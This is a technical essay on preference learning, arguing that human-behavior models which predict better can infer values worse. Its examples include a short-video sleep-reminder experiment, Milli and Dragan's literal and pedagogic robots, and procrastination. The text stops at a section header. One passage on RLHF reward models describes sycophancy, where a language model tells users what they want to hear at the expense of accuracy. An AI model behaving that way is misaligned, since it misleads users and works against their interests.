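# When Better Models of Human Behavior Make Preference Learning Worse

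## Predicting behavior and inferring values

A preference learner is a system that infers what people value from their behavior or feedback and then acts on the inference. Video feeds, assistive robots and chat assistants all contain one in some form. Engineers build them because it is easier to watch what people do than to write down what they want. Each has a human model, which predicts how people behave, and relies on a link, the assumption that connects values to behavior (such as "people click on what they like"). A better human model often makes a better preference learner, but if the link is wrong, a system can predict people's behavior more accurately and still serve them worse.

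A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms comes close to a real instance. In spring 2022, twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips for the platform telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got the ordinary feed. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

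Their explanation is that the campaign's reminders gave the recommender evidence on whether some users would watch celebrity content. It had little such evidence before, because the feed had rarely offered those users celebrity content. After the campaign, the feed shifted toward related categories such as games, anime and sports, and users watched a larger share of what it offered in almost every category.

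Luo and colleagues did not measure the recommender's accuracy directly, and they did not measure well-being, so two steps in this account are inferences. They inferred better matching from the share of recommended videos that people went on to watch, and they could not fully rule out that the clips had just made users like the platform more. More viewing at 3 a.m. ran against the campaign's aim, but some viewers may have been glad of it. Other evidence is mixed. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Participants with an incentive to switch off personalization later used the app less and reported working or studying more efficiently, but those who gave up the app for the full four weeks reported worse mental health.

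### Prediction, inference and decision

Three measures of success are easy to confuse. Predictive accuracy is how well a model of human behavior forecasts what people do. Inferential accuracy is how well the values inferred with that model match the person's actual values. Decision quality is how good the system's resulting actions are according to those actual values. Researchers usually represent values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or outcome based on how good it is for the person.

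Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the first two measures an exact form. Take a set of records, each pairing a person's true objective θ with the behavior x that the person produced, and a human model m(x | θ). The predictive likelihood of the model is the product, over all records, of m(x | θ), the probability it gave to the behavior that occurred. The inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true objectives once Bayes' rule has turned it around:

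m(x | θ)·p(θ) / Σ m(x | θ′)·p(θ′)

where p(θ) is the probability of the objective before any behavior comes in, and the sum runs over all candidate objectives θ′. What counts for inference is how well the model tells one objective from another. A model can gain predictive likelihood by describing habits that people show whatever they want, and those gains cancel between the top and the bottom of the fraction. Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can beat another on prediction and lose to it on inference.

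Decision quality can diverge from both predictive accuracy and the accuracy of inferred values. A learner that is mistaken about someone's values may still act well if the same action is best under both the true and the mistaken values. Decision quality is also the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody observes values directly. Experimenters get around this by assigning people an objective and paying them for reaching it, or by falling back on what people say they want when asked (stated preferences).

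### Inversion and direct scoring

Most preference learners follow one of two designs. In the first, inversion, the engineer writes down a model of how values produce behavior, p(behavior | values), and runs it backward with Bayes' rule:

p(values | behavior) ∝ p(behavior | values) · p(values)

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts behavior from beliefs and desires a forward model, and one that infers beliefs and desires from behavior an inverse model. The inverse model uses the forward model. Psychologists use the same approach, which they call Bayesian inverse planning, to describe how people infer each other's mental states. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs and goals to include, and *MindZero* (2026) applies the same approach to assistance, inferring a user's goal from their actions so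 far and offering help with it. Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this inference requires an assumption about how preferences relate to behavior.

The alternative is direct scoring. Here the engineer trains a predictor of behavior and treats its output as a measure of value. X (2026), in its public description of the feed on the social network formerly called Twitter, gives the whole rule in one line:

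score = Σ weight × P(action)

For each candidate post, a neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The weights link predicted behavior to values by setting how much each action counts as evidence about whether the post was worth showing.

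Most of those actions are engagement, the measured use of a platform. Treating engagement as a measure of value applies the idea of revealed preference, which assumes that people's choices show what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* contrasts revealed preference with a more reflective notion of what users prefer.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that many systems use direct scoring where the task calls for inversion. Developers need psychology to convert behavior into a preference, just as a submarine commander needs physics to convert a sonar ping's return time into a distance. One of the paper's examples is a smart pantry that restocks the snacks its owner overeats. Another is software that reads X-rays, which developers usually train on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists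 make more errors when they are tired, and by one estimate the paper cites, errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Software that perfectly predicted radiologists' diagnoses would reproduce those errors along with their expertise. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that algorithms are accurate but miss what users prefer wherever psychological biases drive behavior.

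Under inversion, improving the human model may repair the link between behavior and values, because the link is part of that model. Under direct scoring, a better predictor doesn't change the link. Even if X predicted every click perfectly, its scoring weights would be no more correct than before.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

Inversion needs a specific formula for p(behavior | values), and the usual one describes a noisily rational person. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

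P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(a′))

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) traces the rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959. With two options it reduces to a function of the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that at 1 a.m. sleep is worth 2 to someone and another video is worth 1. The person goes to bed with probability 0.73 if β = 1, 0.95 if β = 3, and 0.5 if β = 0.

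Developers also use this two-option form to train language models. They collect human judgments on pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a network that scores a language model's outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as holding β fixed across all annotators and comparisons. A reward model combines the two designs, because developers fit it by inverting a choice formula and then use its output as a direct score. If annotators approve of flattery, the score rewards it too, and the result is sycophancy, in which the language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

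Some errors in the formula are harmless. Suppose a learner sees someone choose the video over sleep on 73% of nights. It infers that the video is worth 1 more than sleep if it assumes β = 1, or 0.5 more if it assumes β = 2, but it ranks the video higher in both cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a demonstrator whose randomness differs from the assumed level looks like one with a rescaled reward, and that rescaling a reward function does not change which action is best.

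The formula misinterprets systematic errors when most people make them. For any positive β, it predicts that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so a mistake that most people make is interpreted as a preference. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the "Linda" question from psychology. After reading about a politically active philosophy graduate, most people rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although the first can't be more probable than the second. A reward model fitted to their answers would learn to favor the fallacy.

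Suppose the late-night viewer values sleep over another video by a margin of 1 but cannot stop scrolling, and so watches on 73% of nights. One human model treats the choice as a coin flip. Its forecast of 50% is poor, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of 0.11 from the person's actual behavior. But it supports no conclusion about values, and a system that tosses a coin between ending the session and queuing another video loses 0.5 a night on average. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 forecasts 73%, with a KL divergence of zero. However, it ranks the video above sleep, so the system queues a video every night and loses 1 a night, twice as much as with the coin toss.

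Nobody thinks the Boltzmann model is literally true. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person would need a perfect estimate of every action's reward to follow it exactly, which rules out the limited reasoning the model is supposed to allow for. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, when evaluators attend to different things, the fitted reward can be wrong even with unlimited comparisons. Changing the assumed link between reward and choice can help. Horter and colleagues lowered β for comparisons that another language model flagged as probably biased, and the models they trained chose the biased answer less often.

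### Why a good fit need not recover the hidden variable

A model is misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. Steinhardt makes the general argument about the consequences in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. It applies to any model with an input x, an observed output y, and a hidden variable z between them. In a model of shoppers, x is what the analyst knows about the shopper, y is the purchase, and z is the shopper's utility function.

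The standard procedure first fits the model's parameters to predict y from x as well as possible, summing over all values z might take. It then holds the parameters fixed and infers the distribution of z given x and y. If the model is well specified and some technical conditions hold, this procedure returns the right distribution over z given enough data. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee. As Steinhardt writes, "just because we call z 'the utility function' does not make it so." The fitting step favors any setting of z that helps to predict y, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the shopper's head.

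For example, people want cold drinks more on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute this variation to another recorded fact that correlates with warm weather. It may also become less certain about everyone's utilities, or move the utilities of different drinks closer together so that noise can account for the switching. Each adjustment improves the fit to purchases but distorts the estimate of what people like. This is different from overfitting, where a flexible model fits noise in a small sample and more data is the remedy. Here more data does not remove the error, just as a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however many points there are. The line's slope also depends on which part of the curve the points came from.

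A reader commented on the post that a capable enough learner would abandon the line, try other curve shapes and settle on the right one. This is true of the line, because its errors are visible in the data. The late-night viewer is a harder case because a model on which the person loves videos and a model on which the person cannot stop watching both predict 73%, and no number of 1 a.m. choices can distinguish them. Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions across many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. That would catch any error about values that changes behavior somewhere, but Steinhardt concedes that it does not guarantee that z matches reality.

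### An illustration: when less noise means a worse choice

Steinhardt argues that inference can go wrong but doesn't specify when better prediction makes the outcome worse. A small illustrative calculation gives one such condition for direct scoring. It does not describe an actual platform.

A system must pick one of n options. Each has a value V to the person and a behavior score B, such as the minutes the person would spend on it. The pairs (V, B) are drawn independently from the same joint normal distribution with mean zero. For each option, the system has only a prediction S of B, equal to B plus independent normal noise with variance s². It picks the option with the highest S.

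For an option with prediction S, the expected value is S·Cov(V,B)/(Var B + s²), because the noise adds to the variance of S but has no covariance with V. The highest of n predictions is on average e_n·√(Var B + s²), where e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Putting the second expression in place of S in the first gives

expected value of the pick = e_n · Cov(V,B) / √(Var B + s²)

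Less noise makes the denominator smaller, which moves the result further from zero without changing its sign, which is set by the covariance. For example, we can use ten options, for which e_n is about 1.54, and set Var B = 1.

| Cov(V,B) | Noise variance 1 | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.33 | −0.46 |

In the bottom row, noise limited the harm to the person by keeping the system from reliably finding the most compulsive option. A longer menu has a similar effect to a more accurate predictor. With a hundred options and no noise, −0.46 becomes −0.75.

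Better prediction can lead to worse picks even when behavior has a positive covariance with value. The formula covers only improvements that remove pure noise, and the effect of other improvements depends on which part of behavior the model learns to predict. Suppose behavior is the sum of two independent parts, liking and compulsion, each with variance 0.5, and their covariances with value are +0.4 and −0.1. The covariance of behavior as a whole with value is then +0.3. A model that predicts only liking yields picks worth 0.87 on average, while a model that predicts both parts, and therefore behavior, perfectly yields picks worth 0.46.

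The covariance can also change between training and use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious component. In its simple example, the reward looks predictive on the training data, but optimizing a language model for it lowers the rate at which people would accept the outputs.

### Three checks

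The cases that researchers cite for this problem vary a good deal in what they establish, and three questions sort them.

Evidence that prediction improved should come from forecasts of behavior that was not already in the model's data. A rise in usage is not enough, because usage can rise for other reasons.

A more accurate human model makes decisions worse if the same system would have served the person's actual values better with the less accurate model. Many results show only that the more accurate model failed to help. This weaker finding fits both the middle row of the table and a link too weak to matter, and it gives no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

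Better predictions can fail to improve decisions even when there is no mistake about values. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes a very large streaming experiment that compared ways of deciding which treatment each user should get. Algorithms that aimed at better predictions of outcomes or effects did not necessarily assign treatments better. Even with over half a billion training observations, the policy built to directly predict the best assignment produced the most streams. The goal was the number of streams, which is behavior, so a faulty link between behavior and values could not have caused this result. The cleanest way to test whether that link is the cause in other cases is to change it while leaving the predictor alone, and see whether the decisions recover.

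The sleep-reminder experiment has no such test. The platform weights predicted viewing, likes and shares to suit its business goals, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a system whose real aim is engagement has no inversion problem. Whether its link failed depends on whether the feed was meant to find what people value or only what they will watch.

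## Robots learning a goal from human teachers

In experiments on teaching robots, unlike in the sleep-reminder experiment, researchers assign each person a goal and can check whether the robot infers it. Milli and Dragan used such data to compare two models of how people give demonstrations. One model predicted the human teachers better, but the robot was slightly worse at inferring their goals when it used that model instead of the simpler one.

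The two models differ in whether they assume people are trying to be understood. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner does it efficiently, while someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat.

### Literal and pedagogic humans

Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference between literal and pedagogic humans with a lawn. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement, and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass by watching one person go past. A literal human just pursues the goal. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so they take each half the time. If the grass is forbidden, they take the pavement. A pedagogic human chooses the route that teaches the robot most, and so always walks on the grass when it is allowed.

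A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. If the person walks on the grass, both robots conclude that it is allowed. They disagree when the person takes the pavement. Suppose that each robot starts out thinking that the grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden. The literal robot then calculates

P(allowed | pavement) = (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = 1/3

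The pedagogic robot puts the probability at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

Either robot can be mismatched with its teacher. A literal robot that watches a pedagogic human infers too little. It still gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed, although the teacher's choice of the pavement rules that out. A pedagogic robot that watches a literal human infers too much. Half the time when the grass is allowed, the robot becomes certain that it is forbidden.

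### The payoff ranking

Designers often do not know which kind of person will use a robot, so Milli and Dragan asked which of these mistakes is worse. Their answer applies to every common-payoff game, which is any task where the person and the robot share one score. Let U(H, R) be the score when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The score can be the reward the robot later earns for the person or the accuracy of the robot's inference. H0 is the literal human, H1 the pedagogic human, R0 the literal robot and R1 the pedagogic robot.

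The proof needs two assumptions. Each robot is a best response to the human it expects, so no other robot would score higher with that human. The pedagogic human, when paired with the literal robot, scores at least as well as the literal human would. People don't have to be perfect teachers, or even rational, as long as their attempts to teach do no harm. Under these assumptions,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

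Each inequality takes one step:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so replacing R1 with R0 cannot raise the score.
2. With R0 as the robot, H1 scores at least as well as H0.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so replacing R0 with R1 cannot raise the score.

The reasoning could continue to higher levels, with a person who teaches the pedagogic robot and a robot that expects to be taught that way. The proof holds for any two neighboring levels.

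We can put numbers on the lawn example. Suppose that the robot later has a chance to cut across the lawn on an errand. This is worth 4 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and going around is worth 0. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal robot still cuts across, because 1/3 · 4 − 2/3 · 1 is greater than zero. The pedagogic robot goes around. The average scores are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
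|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

The two mismatched pairs score 1.5 and 1, in the order that the theorem requires. However, these pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can usually choose only the robot. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's, but not that the literal robot does better on average. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot scores 0.5 more than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.5 less with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than half of people are pedagogic.

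Results from artificial teachers and learners fit the top and bottom rows of this table. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), the best combination was a teacher that avoided ambiguous demonstrations and a learner that assumed the teacher would do so. This pair learned to reach every goal twice as fast as a naive teacher with a literal learner. On a combined measure of inferring and reaching goals, it scored 1, while the naive and literal pair scored 0.82.

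A pedagogic robot that watches a literal human unsurprisingly performs worse, because it has the wrong human model. None of the results so far involve a better predictor doing worse. Milli and Dragan got a more surprising result when they tested the robots on real people who were trying to teach.

### Results with real teachers

The demonstrations came from *Showing versus Doing*. Ho and colleagues recruited sixty people online and excluded two because of missing data, leaving 29 in each of two groups. Participants moved a circle across a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Participants were told which colors were safe, and each completed one round under every reward function.

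Participants in the literal group earned a bonus only for their own points. Those in the teaching group also knew that another person would learn from watching their moves, then use that knowledge on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to their own bonus.

The instructions led participants in the teaching group to detour over several safe colors and sometimes loop back and forth between them. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the literal group, but earned no fewer points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. The algorithm recovered the reward function better from the teaching group's demonstrations. This result confirms the middle inequality of the ranking with real people, since teaching helped even a learner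 that doesn't account for it.

Milli and Dragan took their human models from a follow-up by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal model is the Boltzmann model, applied to the total reward that each move can lead to. The pedagogic model has the same form but adds a bonus for teaching to the reward for each move:

r′ = r + κ · (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

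Here κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Each robot starts by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, updates the probabilities after every move, and finally guesses the most probable one. Milli and Dragan scored the robots by how often this guess was right. A random guess would be right one time in eight.

On demonstrations simulated from the models, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with pedagogic humans, as the theorem requires. With the real teaching group, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot with the literal group had the lowest accuracy of any pairing. It was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with the teaching group, so the theorem's ordering of the two mismatched pairs did hold for real people.

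The pedagogic model nevertheless predicted the teaching group's moves better than the literal model did. A later analysis of the same demonstrations supports this. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) fitted a literal and a teaching model to each participant. In the teaching group, the teaching model improved the fit by far more than its extra parameters could explain (χ² = 391.6 on 87 degrees of freedom). The improvement in the literal group was not significant (χ² = 100.8, p = 0.15).

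The 2018 follow-up chose its parameters to make simulated paths resemble those of these same participants. The results therefore don't test how well the models predict new behavior, which would be the best evidence. But the models have only a few adjustable parameters, so overfitting is unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

The evidence that inference got worse is much weaker. Milli and Dragan conclude from their ranking that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is trying to teach. For people who are trying to teach, that conclusion rests on a difference that could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a clearly better model of teachers brought the robot no detectable benefit.

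### Why the teaching model did not help

Milli and Dragan's first explanation was that people asked to teach do not always do so. The lawn example suggests why this would hurt the pedagogic robot more. When a person walks over a purple tile, either robot can take it as evidence that purple is safe. But the pedagogic robot also infers that purple is probably dangerous if the teacher skips it. This inference is wrong whenever a teacher skips a safe color out of haste or forgetfulness.

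The individual data fit this account. The literal model described 89.7% of people in the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model described only 70.0% of people in the teaching group better. Milli and Dragan then simulated a teaching group that followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

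They also tried a mixture within each person. At every move, the simulated person acts on the pedagogic model with probability α and on the literal model with probability 1 − α:

P(move) = α · P_pedagogic(move) + (1 − α) · P_literal(move)

For the teaching group as a whole, α = 0.5 fitted best. With teachers simulated at that value, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time. But the best α varied a lot between individuals and tended to cluster around two separate values. When Milli and Dragan simulated each person with their own α, the robot's accuracy fell back to 90%.

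This accounts for a loss of only about ten percentage points. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal robot, but with real teachers it did no better. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways nobody had identified, and that the literal robot coped better with these departures.

Milli and Dragan's literal robot may have been robust partly because it assumed that people's choices are noisy. In the 2018 follow-up, simulated people who were just doing the task chose almost perfectly (β = 12.5 in the Boltzmann formula), but the naive observer, which corresponds to the literal robot, assumed much noisier people (β = 0.33). An observer that assumes more noise draws weaker conclusions from any one move. This explanation assumes that Milli and Dragan's robot used the same setting.

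They also used the mixture model to test directly whether better prediction helps. It fitted the teaching group far better than either pure model, so they gave it to the robot in place of the pedagogic model. The robot's guesses about real teachers did not improve. It also made no difference to estimate how pedagogic each person was.

Even a mixture with α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 fitted far better than a pure model, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some moves that people make, and adding a little of the other model makes those moves more probable. If this increase is the same under all eight reward functions, the fit improves a great deal but the robot learns nothing more about which colors are safe.

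Human observers did benefit from knowing that someone was teaching. In the 2018 follow-up, new participants watched the same demonstrations and judged which colors were safe. Some read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to teach them. Reading this raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.14. Seeing a demonstration from the teaching group rather than the literal group raised the odds by a factor of 1.5.

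The theorem suggests that observers should do worse when they wrongly believe that a literal demonstrator is teaching. *Communication in Action* found no clear sign of this, since the benefit of the information did not differ detectably between the two kinds of demonstration. It also reports a similar pattern for computer observers that learned from the same demonstrations. This does not quite contradict Milli and Dragan, because the measures differ. *Communication in Action* scored the computer observers by the probability they gave to the right answer for each color, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if it was right about all three.

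### A better predictor that infers worse

The experiment leaves open whether a more predictive human model can make inference worse. Milli and Dragan prove that it can with an example small enough to check by hand. The example has two possible objectives, θ1 and θ2, and three possible behaviors, x1, x2 and x3. The data consist of nine records. Two models, m1 and m2, give the probability of each behavior under each objective.

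| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with θ1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Records with θ2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| m1, given θ1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| m1, given θ2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| m2, given θ1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| m2, given θ2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The models differ only on θ2. In the data, θ2 led to x2 in two of six cases and to x3 in the other four. m1 matches these frequencies exactly, while m2 reverses them.

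The predictive likelihoods of the two models are:

m1: (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ = 64/19,683

m2: (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683

By this measure, m1 predicts the data four times as well as m2.

For the inferential likelihood, Milli and Dragan assume a uniform prior, which makes θ1 and θ2 equally probable before any behavior comes in. Under both models, x1 can only come from θ1 and x3 can only come from θ2, so these six records contribute a factor of 1 each. The comparison depends on the three records with x2, of which one has θ1 and two have θ2. After seeing x2, m1 gives each objective a probability of 1/2. m2 gives 1/3 to θ1 and 2/3 to θ2. The inferential likelihoods are therefore

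m1: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

m2: (1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

The model that better predicts human behavior is worse at inference. The paper misprints the figure for m2 as (1/3)(2/3)³, about 0.099, which is less than the figure for m1 and would contradict the claim. The claim holds with the value in the paper's table of probabilities, 4/27.

The difference can also affect decisions. Suppose a robot must name the objective after seeing x2. With m1, it can only toss a coin, and will be right in 1.5 of the three cases on average. With m2, it names θ2 and is right in two.

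### Two errors that offset each other

m2 wins even though it is wrong about behavior, because the assumed prior is wrong as well. The data contain three records with θ1 and six with θ2, so θ2 is twice as common, while the uniform prior treats the two as equally common. m2 exaggerates how often θ2 leads to x2, and it does so by exactly a factor of two. When a robot with m2 sees x2, the exaggeration makes up for the underestimate in the prior, and the robot arrives at the correct odds.

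If we replace the uniform prior with the true frequencies, 1/3 and 2/3, the result reverses. After x2, m1 now gives θ1 and θ2 probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which match the data. m2 gives 1/5 and 4/5, so its probability for θ2 is too high.

| Inferential likelihood | Uniform prior | Correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| m1 (correct about behavior) | 1/8 = 0.125 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |
| m2 (wrong about behavior) | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 16/125 = 0.128 |

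An engineer who starts with m2 and a uniform prior has two errors but the best attainable score, 0.148. Correcting only the model lowers the score to 0.125, and correcting only the prior lowers it to 0.128. Correcting both brings it back to 0.148. So when two errors offset each other, correcting only one can make the system perform worse.

Bayes' rule shows where the advantage in prediction went. For every record,

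m(x | θ) · p(θ) = p(θ | x) · p(x)

The left side is the model's prediction of the behavior, multiplied by the prior. On the right, p(θ | x) is the inference about the objective, and p(x) is the probability the model and prior together assign to the behavior when the objective is unknown. Both models use the same prior, so any advantage in prediction must come from the terms on the right. With the uniform prior, m1 is 4.74 times as good as m2 at forecasting which behaviors occur overall, and 0.84 times as good at identifying objectives. The product of these is the factor of four. A robot that has already watched the behavior doesn't need to forecast it, so only the 0.84 matters for learning the objective.

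### The same problem with a correct prior

A wrong prior cannot explain Milli and Dragan's result. Every participant completed one round under each of the eight reward functions, so all eight were equally common, as the robots assumed. Milli and Dragan suggest only that the gap between prediction and inference may help explain their result. If it does, the gap must have a different cause here than in the nine records.

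One model can predict behavior better than another but infer people's goals less accurately, even when the prior is correct, as long as both models are imperfect. For example, suppose people are heading for a goal on the left or the right, with both equally common. They walk slowly 90% of the time, whatever their goal, and set off toward it 80% of the time. Speed and direction are independent. Model A is right about speed but treats direction as a coin toss, and Model B does the reverse.

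Model A predicts the observed behavior better than model B, giving it a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.36 compared with 0.30. But speed contains no information about the goal, so a robot with model A can only guess the goal, while a robot with model B is right 80% of the time.

If a model is exactly right about how each goal leads to behavior, and the prior is also right, then the inferences are exactly right and no other model can do better on average. The risk comes from partial improvements, such as a model that gets people's speed right but not their direction.

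### Fitting for inference, and helping people teach

The obvious remedy is to choose the human model with the highest inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan point out that this is harder to compute, because the denominator of the formula adds up the probabilities of the behavior under every possible objective. This is manageable with eight reward functions, but with a large or continuous set, the computer would have to predict people's behavior under a huge number of candidate goals each time it adjusted the model.

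In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behavior, without a model of that behavior. The training examples are recordings of behavior for which the true rewards are known. One part of the network condenses several recordings into a summary of the task. Another part uses this summary to predict the reward of a given state of the world. Training reduces the error in the predicted rewards, so it does not favor capturing habits that are unrelated to the goal.

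Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this method approaches the best possible inference as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, it came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of learning from flawed behavior. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

On Milli and Dragan's nine records, a method of this kind would learn that x2 means θ1 one time in three and θ2 two times in three. It would reach the best score, 4/27, without anyone having to choose a prior. But it would also assume that θ2 is twice as common as θ1, as it was in the training data. If the two objectives were equally common among later users, the correct probabilities after x2 would be 1/2 each, but the network would still give 1/3 and 2/3. An engineer using m1 could correct for this by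 changing the prior. Schwarzer and colleagues state that their method requires behavior in use to come from the same distribution as behavior in training. The method also needs examples with known rewards, which are hard to get outside tasks where an experimenter assigns the goal.

Milli and Dragan prefer instead to keep the robot simple and help people teach it. The middle inequality of their ranking supports this. A literal robot learns better when people give more informative demonstrations, and it does not have to guess whether they are teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested guidance for novices teaching a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. They derived the guidance from machine teaching, which works out which examples would best instruct a given learner. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill that people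 had practiced teaching and by 70% on skills they had not practiced.

None of this implies that better human models usually do harm. In simulations with biased decision-makers, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that knowing the type of bias was often enough. Inference that assumed the right type but the wrong strength was still much better than inference with the Boltzmann model. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a replacement for the Boltzmann model and hypothesizes that a model that predicts behavior more accurately will also infer preferences more accurately. It tests this on simulated demonstrations drawn from one model or the other.

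Simulations are limited here because the simulated people follow rules that the researchers wrote. In Milli and Dragan's simulations the pedagogic robot did better, but its advantage disappeared with real teachers. Dragan nevertheless concluded in the talk *Optimized Misalignment* that better human models will probably lead to better reward models. The argument relies on a bound that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The proof requires an assumption about behavior that Dragan described as probably not quite true of people.

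## Inferring what procrastinators and hurried shoppers want

Milli and Dragan's participants had a clear goal and acted on it. Outside a laboratory, people put off things they care about, give in to temptation and overlook options. A learner that ignores these habits can have plenty of accurate data and still infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 sequel to Steinhardt's post on misspecified models, give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day.

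### Alice's nine days

Each day, Alice either works or waits. Waiting gives her a utility of 0, and working gives her −1 because the task is tedious. Working also earns her a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. She can't earn the reward after the deadline. A learner has to estimate R by seeing only whether she works or waits each day.

A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. If R is greater than 1, the task is worth doing, and doing it at once avoids the penalty for lateness. So if Alice waits on the first day, either R is less than 1 or she has made a mistake.

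Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of human behavior. The rational model assumes that Alice chooses the better option, apart from random noise of unknown strength. The discounting model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which even a short delay makes a reward count for much less. After Alice has put off the task for six days, the rational model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. The discounting model never assigns this a high probability. When Alice finally does the task on the ninth day, the rational model's estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before the first day.

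A simplified version shows why. Suppose the rational model has only two explanations, equally probable at first. Either Alice doesn't care about the task and waits 99.9% of the time, or she picks at random each day. Six days of waiting favor the first explanation by 64 to 1, and eight days by 254 to 1. But someone who doesn't care almost never does the task, so when Alice does it on the ninth day, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of random choice. Random choices contain no information about R, so the estimate moves back toward its starting point.

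In the simplified version, the model's forecasts also improve while its inference gets worse. It gives Alice a 75% chance of waiting before the first day and a 99% chance after six days, and it is right about the next two days. An assistant that relied on it on day seven would have no reason to remind her of the deadline.

However, only the amount of data changes in Alice's case, while the human model stays the same. The case shows that more data can make inference worse when the link is wrong, but not that a more accurate human model can. In fact, the more realistic of the two models avoids the mistake.

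### Discounting and temptation

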